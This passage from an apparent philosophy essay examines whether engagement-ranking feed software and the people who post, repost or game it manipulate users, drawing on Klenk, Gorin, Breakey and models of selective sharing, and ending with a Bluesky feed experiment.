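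Klenk's other argument is meant to apply to all feed software, whatever its objective. Such software learns correlations. For example, it may find that people aged between 25 and 30 are often interested in travel and like new experiences, and predict that a picture of an unfamiliar place will excite a particular user. On most philosophical accounts, though, a person's reasons don't reduce to her present desires, and nobody can infer them from her behaviour or that of people like her. Klenk concludes that software that works only with correlations can't grasp reasons and therefore can't aim to reveal them. Its dealings with people would then necessarily be manipulative.

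The gap between behaviour and reasons is real. Brown similarly complains that recommenders rely on behavioural signals that match poorly with what users want to want. Someone who always clicks on stories about celebrity divorces may wish that she didn't, but her clicks don't show whether she does. But Klenk's conclusion was about what software can't do, and software has changed since 2020.

### Rankers that read the posts

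A current language model can explain that post A gives anyone taking both medicines a reason to ring a doctor, and that post B names no hospital and offers no evidence. This may not count as grasping reasons in the full philosophical sense, but it is far more than a correlation between age and travel, and the model can use it to sort posts by whether they support their claims. A platform could now build a ranker that takes account of reasons.

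It is less clear that platforms have done so. In the notes to its May 2026 release, X (2026) describes the central model of its "For You" feed as "Grok-based", after the company's language model. X adapted the architecture of Grok-1, but the model still forecasts the user's reactions from her past engagement. X adds that it has removed every hand-designed feature. If anything, that makes the central model more dependent on recorded behaviour than older rankers, which is what Klenk objected to.

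A separate service called Grox does examine what posts contain, to detect spam, categorize posts, enforce rules and perform similar tasks. The developer Mehmet Aras, who read its code, reports in *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* that Grox gives posts a quality score and a "slop" score (slang for low-effort, mass-produced material), and grades replies from 0 to 3 based partly on the surrounding conversation. The public release omits the instructions that tell the model what counts as quality, and the code doesn't show how the live feed uses the results. The file that produces the quality score has "banger", slang for a hit, in its name, but this only hints that the score may measure how likely a post is to be a hit. A score for well-supported claims would lead to the opposite conclusion about post B.

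Even a ranker that represented the meaning of every post perfectly might use that information to predict engagement. It could classify post B as baseless, predict that many readers will rush to say so, and raise the post's forecast of replies. Con artists likewise use their understanding of other people's reasons to deceive them. A ranker that can represent reasons would therefore still fall under clause (b) unless it were built to select for them.

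Software can also have the function of revealing reasons without grasping them. A smoke alarm understands nothing, but its makers chose a loud noise triggered by smoke because the noise alerts people to a reason to leave the building. If functions can stand in for aims in an argument that software manipulates, they must also be able to do so in an argument that it doesn't. Klenk's later account therefore undercuts his earlier claim that software that can't grasp reasons necessarily manipulates. It doesn't undercut the argument from crowding out, which depends entirely on what the ranker's objective contains.

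### The ranker as a conduit

A platform might object that the man wrote post B and its ranker passed it on unchanged. It might compare itself to a telephone company, which people don't accuse of manipulation when a swindler makes a call.

The defence conflates why the post says what it says with why this user sees it now. The man's choices explain the wording, but they can't explain why the post appeared at the top of this user's feed at bedtime, since he doesn't know she exists. The ranker's forecast that she would reply, multiplied by the weight on replies, explains that placement. In Klenk's notation, the ranker's *m* is showing this post to this person in this position, and clause (b) concerns what explains that choice. Klenk's school board likewise cooks none of the food and exerts its influence only by moving it.

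A telephone company connects callers to the numbers they dial. If it learned to recognize swindlers and sent their calls to whoever was likely to stay on the line longest, it would no longer just be passing calls along, even though the swindlers would still be doing all the talking.

The defence holds for parts of a platform that take no account of expected reactions, such as private messages or a chronological feed. It holds to some degree for ranked posts from accounts the user follows, because her decision to follow them is part of the reason she sees them. It is also right about the wording, since showing post B doesn't make the ranker the source of a false story about nurses. A verdict against the ranker doesn't settle how to judge the man's conduct. The two explanations are independent for post B, though they aren't always, as the teacher's alarmed first line shows.

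### Nudges, chocolate and interview suits

The most common complaint about the indifference view is that it counts almost everyone as a manipulator. Klenk's list includes a mother who promises her son chocolate tomorrow if he goes to bed now. Klenk accepts that the school board's rearranged counter is manipulative, and that much ordinary selling would be too.

Some of these cases may not fit the definition as neatly as Klenk thinks. By promising chocolate, the mother openly gives the boy a reason to go to bed. Klenk says in the same paper that trading with someone involves representing that person's reasons for acting, and a bedtime bribe looks like a trade. Perhaps the mother hides only better reasons, such as that he will be tired in the morning. Whether she manipulates him would then depend on which reasons a method has to reveal, and Klenk lists that among the questions he has yet to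 answer.

Other cases do fit Klenk's definition, which is awkward for him. He argues against the older idea that manipulation is whatever lies between persuasion and coercion, using an example from Noggle. Dressing up for a job interview is neither persuasion nor coercion, but it doesn't look like manipulation either. Yet an applicant who wears a suit because suits work on interviewers has chosen a method for its effect, without asking whether it reveals any reason to hire him. Klenk's own definition therefore seems to count wearing the suit as manipulation, although he used the example to show that the older definition was too broad.

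His main reply is that he uses "manipulative" largely as a descriptive word for a kind of influence, which leaves open whether a given instance is wrong. Parents, for example, may often be right to manipulate small children. He does give the word a little moral weight, since he thinks manipulating someone is worse than persuading her if everything else is equal, and he speaks of "a slight blemish".

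The reply works, but it makes the verdict on rankers much less interesting. If the ranker that promoted post B manipulates in the same sense as a tempting salad counter, calling it manipulative is not yet a criticism. Anyone who wants to object to the ranker has to add that it exploits a weakness, leaves people misinformed, or keeps them longer than they would choose. The moral objection then rests mostly on these additions, which are close to what Barnhill and Pepp and colleagues already include in their definitions.

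Klenk also relies at times on the stronger meaning of "manipulation" that he has given up. In Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), he defends the study of manipulation on the grounds that if we found YouTube's recommender manipulative, we would immediately learn about its "ethical status". On his own definition, we would learn very little about it. Regulators and the public still understand the word in its ordinary sense, so they will think a platform that meets only his weaker definition is manipulative in the stronger sense too. Klenk himself acknowledges that a definition on which generative AI always manipulates would not help anyone separate its legitimate uses from the rest. A definition that covered every engagement ranker, including one that shows only dogs, would have the same fault.

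Klenk does offer one way to separate them. He argues that choosing a manipulative method is some kind of moral failing if a method that isn't manipulative would reach the same goal as efficiently and safely. The company, at least, can check whether such a method exists. As Cunningham reported, platforms have found that they keep more users when they predict quality and rank poor posts lower. If a rating for well-supported claims would keep as many of the fictional platform's users as its heavy reply weight does, the company can't excuse the ranking that put post B first as commercially necessary.

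## Testing whether the person who posts manipulates

The man who wrote post B has intentions, which removes one difficulty that the ranker posed. He can want readers to be angry without caring whether they have anything to be angry about. But his intentions are harder to inspect than a published formula, and he writes both for readers and for the software that chooses who those readers will be.

### Tricking the ranker and manipulating the audience

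A creator games the ranker by falsifying the data it uses to predict how people will react. He might buy likes, get a ring of accounts to reply to each other's posts, or stuff a post with popular search terms unrelated to its subject. He manipulates the audience by provoking readers, creating false suspense or faking feelings.

Suppose the pharmacist hides keywords from a heated political argument in a part of post A that only software reads. The ranker misclassifies her warning as part of the argument and raises the predicted probability of a reply from 0.004 to 0.02. With a reply weight of 20, the post's score rises from 0.26 to 0.58, just above post B's 0.55, so the user sees the warning first. The platform and the creators whose posts moved down have grounds for complaint, but the user doesn't, because she reads the same four accurate sentences as before.

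A person can also manipulate people without distorting a recommender's forecast. Suppose a man who has no dog tells his Mastodon followers that his dog is dying and he can't pay the vet. He manipulates everyone who sends money, but there is no forecast for him to distort because posts on Mastodon appear in chronological order.

Post B doesn't trick the ranker either, because the ranker forecast a reply with probability 0.02 and readers do reply at about that rate. The man is gaming the ranker, a broader category that means adding features to a post that raise its score without making it better for the user. His closing question, which asks whether readers will stand for it, raises the score by making replies more likely, whereas the pharmacist's keywords raise hers by making the forecast wrong. A platform could catch the keywords by comparing its forecasts with what users then did, but that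 check wouldn't flag post B.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) retells an example by Joel Rudinow. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward fakes a suicide attempt. A police officer believes him and takes him to the hospital. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him at the officer's request. The man has changed the officer's beliefs but only the psychiatrist's situation. A ranker is more like the hospital's rules than like either person, since it has no beliefs to corrupt. Tricking the ranker may be dishonest towards the company, but it manipulates users only if it also affects how they think or feel.

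A creator who buys five thousand likes gives the same false evidence to the ranker, which treats likes as a sign of interest, and to readers, who see the total under the post. *Manipulation and the Affective Realm of Social Media* (Fischer, 2022) includes large numbers of likes and shares among the sources of social pressure online.

### Sound arguments from someone who only wants votes

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that manipulation can consist entirely of offering good reasons, though many philosophers have held that it must bypass a person's reason or interfere with it. His main example is Green, a presidential candidate who cares only about global warming and knows she would lose if she campaigned on it. She asks polling experts what voters want, adopts the popular position on everything except emissions, argues for those positions persuasively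 and wins. She then pushes through climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin thinks she acted manipulatively, even though the popular policies may be the right ones, in which case people who voted for her platform had good reasons and acted on them.

Green could be at fault for not caring whether her arguments are good, or for keeping quiet about what she plans to do. Klenk discusses a simpler case, also taken from Gorin, of a politician with no secret plan. She gives voters rational arguments only because she believes they are the most effective way to win, and Klenk thinks that is enough to make her manipulative.

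Many creators resemble this simpler politician. For example, a man with a channel about household finance might explain mortgages clearly and check his figures only because clear and accurate videos get him the most views. He would readily switch to astrology if it drew a larger audience.

The argument for calling the finance man manipulative starts from the philosopher Claudia Mills's observation, which Gorin develops, that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers" and judge them by whether they work. Mills concluded that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. Gorin replies that someone who cares only about what works will use a good reason whenever it works better, as the finance man does. His viewers are getting sound advice because of the current market for videos, and nothing in his attitude towards them would protect them if the market changed.

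The finance man, on the other hand, hasn't done anything to his viewers that they could object to. He doesn't meet Mills's own definition of manipulation, because he offers no bad reasons, or Noggle's, because he doesn't want anyone to make a mistake. The political theorist Keith Dowding, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, sets conditions for fair persuasion that forbid appeals to reasons the speaker doesn't accept. The finance man follows that rule, since he believes everything he says about mortgages, but Green may break it, since she picks policies whether or not she supports them.

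In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) asks whether a method of persuasion would still work if the listener understood it and agreed to it. Green's method wouldn't, because voters who learned about her climate plans would have a reason to vote for someone else. Nor would the method in Gorin's example, where a speaker gives someone two months of honest, sensible advice so that she will believe an enormous lie at the end. But if the finance man told his viewers that he made his videos for the advertising money, his explanation of mortgages would be as useful as before, and they would learn only to keep checking his later videos.

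Someone can pass Breakey's test and still manipulate. Klenk's Marianne knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her, and they succeed anyway. The finance man is different because his method also gives viewers good reasons for what they come to believe. His indifference makes him an unreliable source in the long run, but that fault doesn't seem to be manipulation in the ordinary sense.

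He would lose this defence if he started leaving out important facts. Breakey argues that true and relevant reasons can manipulate when a speaker deliberately withholds facts that the listener would consider important. The charge of manipulation is weaker when the listener has a compelling reason to expect one side of the story, as she does from a salesperson. Viewers of a mortgage advertisement know that it is an advertisement, but viewers of an apparently independent channel don't expect it to leave out the early repayment fee.

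### Provocation and how well it works

Angèle Christin, a communication scholar who studies influencers, told Stanford University (2025) that rage bait is the "negative, vengeful cousin of clickbait". Clickbait gets people to click by teasing their curiosity, while rage bait stirs up negative feelings and often provokes harsh comments. She sees forerunners of rage bait in two centuries of popular news.

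In *Emotion Sells*, Shin, DeFelice and Kim compared rage bait and "information bait" in news headlines on social media. Rage bait uses mockery, insults or other cues to outrage, while information bait holds back a key detail to make readers curious. The researchers sorted 568 Facebook headlines from 95 American outlets and classed about 18% as rage bait and another 14% as information bait, according to Public Health Post's *This Headline Will Make You Angry… And That’s the Point*.

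Readers were nearly three times as likely to share rage bait as posts with plain headlines, and they left more comments and angry reactions on it. Curiosity bait got fewer likes, shares and comments. Conservative outlets and those that began online used rage bait much more than liberal and traditional ones. The types of outlet didn't differ significantly in how often they used curiosity bait.

The headlines mostly covered controversial subjects such as COVID-19 vaccines and jobs, so rage bait is probably rarer in news as a whole. The subject may also explain part of the threefold difference, since a story that makes people furious is likely to get both an angry headline and many shares. Curiosity headlines are meant to win clicks, which likes, shares and comments don't measure, so they may have worked better than these results suggest.

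The larger difficulty in judging manipulation is that the researchers classified words, and an editor who is sincerely outraged can write the same headline as one who wants shares. Rousing feelings on purpose isn't always manipulative either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of graphic warnings about smoking, which may tell smokers nothing new but aren't obviously manipulative. On Noggle's account, it depends on whether the influencer is trying to produce a feeling that doesn't suit the situation. Fear is a fitting response to lung cancer, but anger at the nurses in post B is fitting only if they did what the man says.

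Fischer instead defines manipulation as intentionally making an option feel more pleasant or unpleasant so that someone is more likely to choose or avoid it. He doesn't require deception, and his definition would cover even the smoking warnings. He accepts such results because he wants a neutral term. Calling a provocative post manipulative in his sense is therefore not yet a criticism, and neither is calling a ranker manipulative in Klenk's.

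In one of Gorin's cases, officials use a compliant press to frighten the public before introducing a security bill. Frightened people give too much weight to safety and don't examine the bill properly. Anger can help the man behind post B in the same way, because a furious reader is less likely to ask which hospital he means.

News outlets are an imperfect guide to a man whose account earns money per view, because an outlet has a reputation to protect. Marsili (2025), in *How online misinformation works*, argues that people are mostly truthful because those who mislead others lose standing, and that anonymous and unaccountable sources weaken this protection. The man earns money from a false story and, if he posts under an invented name, loses little standing for it. That gives him a stronger motive to mislead than most editors have. But Shin and colleagues measured how audiences respond to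 provocation, so we can't tell from their results how many individual accounts provoke people for platform payments.

### Sharing as a separate act

Suppose the user's cousin sees post B and reposts it. She didn't write it and earns nothing from it, but some of her friends see it only because she reposted it.

Marsili treats reposting as a new kind of speech act with no close equivalent offline. It is unclear whether a repost expresses agreement or simply passes something along, and people are still working out whether reposters should check a story first. Both uncertainties help a reposter deny responsibility if the story is false. Marsili's example is Donald Trump, who retweeted invented crime statistics from a neo-Nazi account and, when an interviewer challenged him, replied that it was only a retweet and hadn't come from him.

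The philosopher Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini argues that sharing a fake story often serves to signal membership of a group. The cousin may repost the story about the nurses to show her friends that she is one of the people who distrust hospitals, whether or not she believes it. In a related paper, *Absurd Stories, Ideologies, and Motivated Cognition*, Bergamaschi Ganapini argues that people who seem to take very strange stories seriously, such as the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, are often imagining them rather than believing them, and use what they imagine to support their group's ideology.

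Marsili notes that people sometimes make obviously false claims because the damage to their credibility makes their commitment to their group more convincing. Sharing fake news does seem to damage credibility. In four experiments with 3,656 participants, Altay, Hacquin and Mercier (2020), in *Why do so few people share fake news?*, found that people and outlets lost trust when they shared fake news, even when the story suited the politics of those judging them. Lawson, Anand and Kakkar (2023), in *Tribalism and Tribulations*, followed 51,537 pairs of Twitter users over time and reported that those who didn't share fake news also faced social penalties. The two findings are compatible, since a group can value someone's loyalty while no longer trusting her information.

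The two ideas are in tension, however. If the cousin can always say that it was only a repost, she risks less by reposting. Her repost is then weaker evidence of loyalty, because someone who isn't loyal could also repost at little risk.

Klenk uses Bergamaschi Ganapini's claim to argue that sharing fake news is typically closer to manipulation than to deception. The sharer picks a story because it communicates group membership effectively, and revealing reasons plays no part in her choice, so she meets Klenk's condition of indifference.

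That conclusion is premature, because Klenk's definition also depends on what the manipulator is trying to bring about. If the cousin wants her friends to believe that she is on their side, her repost gives them a reason to believe it, and quite a good one if she loses something by posting it. She may not be trying to make anyone believe that the nurses really turned patients away, in which case, for that belief, she doesn't meet the condition that manipulators have an aim. So a sincere signal of membership isn't manipulative by Klenk's definition, whichever belief we consider. It may still be negligent, since her friends could easily take the story as news.

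Her repost becomes manipulative if she also wants her friends to be furious with the nurses and doesn't care whether they should be. It is manipulative in a different way if the signal is fake. Gorin describes a candidate named Jones, a religious sceptic who quotes Scripture at rallies so that religious conservatives will think he is like them. Someone who reposts a group's favourite stories to win its trust, while thinking the group ridiculous, does the same thing.

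### The creators of posts A and B

Most of these cases can be decided by asking whether the creator would have had any reason to prefer a fair and careful version of the post if it had reached just as many people. The question holds the audience constant because asking only what the creator would have posted if views hadn't mattered gives strange answers. The man behind post B would have posted nothing if nobody was going to see it, but neither would the pharmacist, since a warning without readers is pointless.

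The pharmacist chose her four sentences and the link because they show readers why the two medicines are dangerous together, and she didn't think about her reach. She isn't trying to cause a mistake, she isn't reckless, and she put nothing in the post to bypass readers' judgment, so she doesn't manipulate them on any of the accounts in the previous section. This is still true when the ranker shows her post to frightened people after eight similar ones, because she had no part in choosing those people or the other posts.

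The man behind post B wouldn't care which version he posted, provided the views were the same. Baron's combination of an aim and recklessness fits him, and so does Klenk's indifference. He also meets the explanatory condition, since the question at the end of his post is there because it provokes people. Noggle's account is the only one that might not count him as a manipulator, because he doesn't know or care whether the story is false and so isn't trying to make readers believe something false. It could still count him as one for making readers angry, if he sees that an unchecked rumour doesn't justify their anger.

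Suppose a hospital turns out to be refusing patients over seventy. Barnhill's account would then probably imply that he didn't manipulate his readers, because their belief is true and their anger may be appropriate. Baron's and Klenk's accounts would still imply that he did, because he was just as careless when he posted it. Their conclusion about his conduct seems better, since he was right only by luck and his readers had no way of knowing that.

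These cases are easy to judge because the motives are given. Real creators usually have several. A pharmacist may want both to prevent an accident and to gain followers, and she may not know which mattered more when she chose her wording. It is even harder to tell when years of feedback have shaped a creator's style. A sincere denial doesn't settle whether someone is manipulating, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Kate Manne's fictional example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents look like an attempt to make them feel guilty, though Joan has no conscious intention of doing so.

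Observers can also wrongly assume that creators do whatever the ranker rewards. In *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?*, Shim and Jhaver (2026) asked 584 creators how they would handle hateful comments. The creators thought that replying would help them most with the recommendation algorithm, but their emotional safety and public image predicted how willing they were to reply, delete or ignore, while the expected help from the algorithm didn't. The survey was about comments, not posts, and people may understate how much they care about reach, but the results still count against treating knowledge of a reward as proof of a motive.

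Klenk suggests comparing the method someone chose with the one they would have chosen if they wanted to reveal reasons, and part of that comparison can be made without knowing what the person was thinking. A man who wanted to show readers that nurses were turning patients away would name the hospital and say how he knew, but Post B does neither. He could have left out such details in haste or to protect a source, so a single post rarely proves much.

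A longer record is better evidence. If the man had posted opposite versions of the same story to different audiences, or tested several openings and kept the angriest, that would be strong evidence that he manipulates. Much of that evidence is in drafts, deleted posts and payment records that outsiders can't see, but they can see how he responds to a correction. If a reader shows him that the story is false and he leaves it up because it is still earning money, his reason for posting is much clearer.

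## When the amplified post is sincere and gives good reasons

The pharmacist wrote post A to warn people, and every sentence in it is true. Suppose the ranker shows it to ninety strangers because it predicts enough likes, shares and replies from them. The ranker takes no account of reasons, although the post consists almost entirely of them. Whether this could be manipulation depends partly on what the ranker is built to get people to do.

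### Reasons for which behaviour

Klenk's definition concerns reasons for *b*, the particular action, thought or feeling that the influencer aims to produce. The pharmacist, the ranker and the platform each have a different *b*, and a post can give excellent reasons for one and none for another.

| Behaviour | Who is after it | Does post A give a reason for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that the two medicines are dangerous together | Pharmacist | Yes: the explanation and the link |
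| Ringing a doctor | Pharmacist | Yes, for anyone who takes both |
| Sharing the post | Ranker | Yes, for anyone who knows someone who might take both |
| Replying to the post | Ranker | Seldom, except to ask a question |
| Scrolling for another twenty minutes | Platform | No |
| Opening the app tomorrow | Platform | A weak one |

The last answer isn't a plain "no" because a useful warning is some evidence that the feed is useful, just as a good meal is a reason to go back to a restaurant. The evidence is weak if the other thirty-four posts are nothing like the warning.

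Klenk reads *b* in this narrow way. In discussing YouTube's "watch next" suggestions in *Rethinking Manipulation*, he asks whether offering someone an extremist video reveals any reasons for watching it, not whether it reveals reasons for extremism. On the same reading, the ranker doesn't manipulate anyone into believing the pharmacist's warning, because it isn't built to produce that belief. At most, it manipulates people into reacting and staying on the platform.

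Amplifying a post may be manipulative even when the post is accurate. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, discusses how true information about the FICO credit score might be used to manipulate borrowers. More than 90% of American lenders use the score, and anyone can find out what kinds of data go into it. Wang argues that this openness serves the lenders, because borrowers learn that the score rewards paying on time, come to see its rules as natural, and stop asking whether it is fair. Wang calls this manipulation because it exploits a vulnerability. Klenk replies that following norms is an ordinary human trait and that nobody has shown it to be a vulnerability. He thinks Wang's worry is sound for a different reason: a company can disclose true information without caring whether it reveals reasons to anyone.

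### Replacing the post and removing its reasons

Klenk describes a typical manipulator as someone who would have chosen the same method even if it hadn't revealed the target's reasons, which suggests a test for rankers.

Suppose a photograph of a sleeping cat replaces post A, the warning, in the pool of candidates, and the ranker makes the same three forecasts for it. The photograph would also score 0.26 and take the same place in her feed. The ranker's selection of post A therefore didn't depend on whether the post gave her reasons.

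This result doesn't require an experiment, because the formula contains only three forecasts and any two posts with the same forecasts must have the same score. The test becomes informative when a platform adds another input. With the quality rating described earlier, at a weight of 0.5, the pharmacist's post came first. If the cat has a rating of zero, it still scores 0.26 and comes last. At a weight of 0.1, the warning and the cat would each come last, behind posts B and C, despite their different scores, so it is better to compare positions than scores.

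The replacement test could seem biased because it holds engagement constant, and reasons might matter by affecting engagement. An alternative test keeps post A but removes its reasons, the explanation and the link, leaving only an instruction never to take the two medicines together. If people had been sharing the post because they could check it, the forecast for a share might fall from 0.01 to 0.006, and the score from 0.26 to 0.22. Any post that scored 0.24 would then rank above the warning, so by this test the reasons contributed to its original rank.

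Klenk counts Gorin's politician as manipulative, although she argues well, because she does so only to win votes. He needs the replacement test to reach this verdict. If her arguments were bad and rational voters stopped believing them, she would drop them, so she would not count as manipulative under the removal test. Under Klenk's gloss, she counts as manipulative only if we imagine bad arguments that work just as well as her good ones. Unlike the removal test, the replacement test rules out reasons that influence the choice of arguments through their effect on the audience.

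### The bookseller

A defender of the ranker can argue that it is enough for a post's reasons to influence the ranking through the audience. A bookseller orders whatever sells. She hasn't read most of her stock, and she would give a dull book as much shelf space as a good one if it sold equally well. But many of her customers choose books on their merits and tell friends which ones were worth reading. Their judgments affect demand, so her shelves reflect the merits of books she has never opened. Few people would say that she manipulates her customers. If users share post A because its reasons are good, the forecast of shares reflects their judgment in the same way, and the ranker tracks reasons through the users who respond to them.

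The defender can add that deferring to users is more respectful than ranking posts by the company's own view of what counts as a good reason. A company that ranked posts that way would be deciding what ought to persuade people. It would also make mistakes that users could have corrected, since a user knows, for example, which medicines she has at home.

The case against the ranker over post B relied on how users reacted, since provocation brought the replies that put the post first. A critic who accepts that kind of explanation for post B also has to accept it for post A, where good reasons may have brought the shares, even though it helps the ranker's defence there.

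Klenk would say what he says about the nutrition app Cronometer's emails, that reasons revealed only as a means don't count. On this view, the reasons in post A are at most a means to getting shares, even if every share came from a careful reader.

The same answer implies that the bookseller manipulates too. Klenk could accept that, since he already thinks much ordinary selling is manipulative, but then the ranker does nothing worse to the pharmacist's readers than a bookshop does to its customers. His later, functional account also makes the answer harder to defend, because he gives no argument for excluding explanations that include the audience's judgment as a step.

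The bookseller reply therefore seems right in principle, but it depends on users engaging because the reasons are good. This is fairly plausible for books, since people pay for them and usually think for a moment first. Many rankers, however, also count seconds of attention, which a user can give without deciding to. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranker favoured political tweets that users wanted to see less of, so users' reactions to those tweets were a poor guide to their own judgment.

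*Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) describes an experiment with about 1,500 participants. Researchers in Copenhagen, Berlin and Dresden varied how software sampled and ranked posts, and found that simple changes could affect what participants came to believe. Participants who used a ranking called the intelligence algorithm made more accurate factual judgments than those whose feeds followed engagement or random order, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*. If engagement reliably reflected people's judgment of good reasons, another ranking should have had less room to do better. The participants were in a controlled experiment, though, and may engage differently from people reading about their own medicines.

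The condition can also hold for one audience and fail for another. Suppose that, among people who take at least one of the pharmacist's two medicines, deleting her explanation cuts the forecast for a share from 0.01 to 0.006, as before. Among people who have spent the week reading frightening stories, deleting it leaves the forecast at 0.01, because they share any warning they see. The ranker applies the same formula to the same post for both groups, but its forecast tracks fear rather than reasons in the second group.

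### How genuine results can mislead

Even if a user responded only to good reasons, the selection of posts could still give her a false picture. Research on tobacco companies shows how selection can mislead in this way. In December 1953, the heads of six American firms agreed to fight the evidence on smoking with science of their own. They planned, in part, to find and promote independent studies that suited them. The next year, their research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet emphasizing such studies.

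Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, call this selective sharing and built a model to find out whether it could work on people who reason perfectly. The model runs as follows:

1. Scientists compare an old treatment, which everyone knows succeeds half the time, with a new one. The new one is slightly better, succeeding, say, 55% of the time, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse.
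2. Each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence in the new treatment. In every round, those who favour it try it on a set number of patients, while the others use the old treatment and learn nothing new.
3. The scientists share their results with colleagues and adjust their confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence.
4. Policy makers start out sceptical. They run no trials, but they hear from some of the scientists and update in the same way.
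5. A propagandist sees every result and passes on to all the policy makers only those that make the new treatment look worse than the old one. He invents nothing and has no influence on the scientists.

The propagandist has many honest but misleading trials to choose from. If the new treatment succeeds 55% of the time and each trial has ten patients, the chance of fewer than five successes is about 26%. More than a quarter of honest trials therefore make the better treatment look worse.

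Under Bayes' rule, each success in a trial moves a policy maker's belief one step towards the new treatment, and each failure moves it one step back. (A step multiplies or divides the odds she gives the new treatment by 0.55 ÷ 0.45, or about 1.22.) An average trial has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, which moves her belief one step forward. The trials that the propagandist selects average about 3.5 successes and 6.5 failures, which moves it three steps back.

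Suppose all twenty scientists in a community are testing the new treatment. In an average round they produce about five trials that suit the propagandist, and these move the policy maker almost 16 steps away from the truth. If she also hears directly from ten of the scientists, she moves ten steps back toward it, so she ends the round about six steps further away, while the scientists get closer. She would have to listen to 16 of the twenty to break even.

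In the simulations too, policy makers exposed to a propagandist often became almost certain of the false view while the scientists settled on the true one. The propagandist did worse when policy makers listened to more scientists, when the new treatment was much better than the old one, and when trials were large enough that few gave misleading results. Adding scientists didn't help policy makers who still listened to the same number of them, because the extra trials gave the propagandist more material.

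Some of the propagandist's power in the model comes from repetition, because a policy maker who hears about a trial from both a scientist and the propagandist counts it twice. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence, especially on policy makers who listened to many scientists, but the results were otherwise similar.

They also replaced the propagandist with a well-meaning journalist who is the policy makers' only source of information. In each round he tries to be fair by reporting one randomly chosen result that favours the new treatment and one that favours the old. If a round produces no result for one side, he repeats the last one he reported for that side. The table gives the average effect of different sources in a single round, calculated for twenty scientists running ten-patient trials.

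| What the policy maker sees | Average movement towards the truth |
|---|---|
| Trials from ten scientists | +10 steps |
| Trials from ten scientists, plus the propagandist's selection | −6 steps |
| Two trials chosen at random | +2 steps |
| One trial for each side, from the fair journalist | +0.5 steps |

The journalist's audience still moves towards the truth, because the trials that favour the better treatment are a little stronger on average, but at about a quarter of the speed it would if he picked two trials at random. In the simulations, policy makers' beliefs were never more accurate under fair reporting than under random reporting, and they were often much less accurate.

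The model is an imperfect guide to social media because its policy makers never suspect that anyone is filtering what they see, while real people sometimes do. But posts are more vulnerable to selection than ten-patient trials, because someone who describes what happened when she took a medicine is reporting a trial with one patient. Weatherall and colleagues point out that a propagandist who could run a thousand one-patient trials and publish only the failures would make the new treatment seem never to work.

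### Selection with no belief in view

A propagandist wants people to hold a particular belief and chooses his material to produce it. An engagement ranker selects posts by the reactions they draw, so it would promote reports that a medicine is safe as readily as reports that it is dangerous if both drew the same reactions. In Klenk's terms, the propagandist's *b* is a belief and the ranker's is a reaction. So the tobacco companies manipulated people into doubting that smoking causes cancer, but a ranker that leaves its users with exaggerated fears hasn't, in that sense, manipulated them into those fears.

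The fair journalist shows that removing the intention doesn't remove the distortion. He still differs from a ranker, because he balances two sides and a ranker picks out what is striking. Weatherall and colleagues also tried a journalist who reported only surprising results. He sometimes led policy makers to the wrong view, but Weatherall and colleagues considered the outcome ambiguous because it depended so heavily on the size of the trials.

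Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall (2023), in *The Best Paper You'll Read Today*, studied this kind of selection with a different model. In it, events vary in size around a true average, and people share a possibly mistaken idea of what is normal. Curators report events accurately, but only those far enough from normal, in either direction, to be interesting. Readers assume that events follow a bell curve and fit one to the reports they see.

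Suppose the true average is 0.5 units above what people consider normal, with a standard deviation of 1, and curators report only events more than 1 unit from normal. The average reported event is then about 1.1 units above normal, so a reader who takes the reports at face value will think the average event is more than twice as far from normal as it is. She will also tend to overestimate how much events vary. Her error about the average depends on people already being wrong about what is normal. If they were right, she would get the average right and misjudge only the variation.

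The results are worse for readers with confirmation bias, who tend to ignore reports far from what they believe. Because nobody reports the moderate cases, these readers drift towards the nearer extreme. Two people who start with the same belief can end up at opposite extremes, depending on which reports they see first. Exaggeration didn't split readers this way, since exaggerated reports still cover the middle of the range. Mohseni and colleagues conclude that people debating social media should pay more attention to which accurate posts users see, and how often, as well as to false posts.

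The difference between a ranker and a propagandist can also narrow over time. Suppose a user reads eight accurate warnings about medicines and becomes frightened. Frightened people react more to warnings, so her recent behaviour leads the ranker to predict that she is more likely to react to a ninth. Nobody at the platform wanted her to believe that medicines are more dangerous than they are, but that belief now helps the feed get reactions from her and partly explains what the ranker shows her next.

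### A test on Bluesky

William Brady, a psychologist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, and his colleagues tested how selection affects real readers, as opposed to the idealized readers in the models, and published the results in *Nature* in May 2026. They used Bluesky because it lets outsiders build feeds. The researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans to use one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. One feed ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and the third reduced the influence of the few extreme accounts that engagement ranking tends to promote.

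The researchers also analysed more than 20 million Bluesky posts to learn what people were saying before any feed made a selection. Nearly a quarter of the posts were political, almost 16% appealed to group loyalty, morality or emotion, and 6% were toxic, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). After the election, people with the engagement feed saw 57.3% more political posts than people with the chronological one. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that the largest increases, in moral outrage and political content, were roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it.

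In weekly surveys, people with the engagement feed overestimated how much others in their network disliked the opposing party. We would expect this from the models, because the feed over-represented hostile posts.

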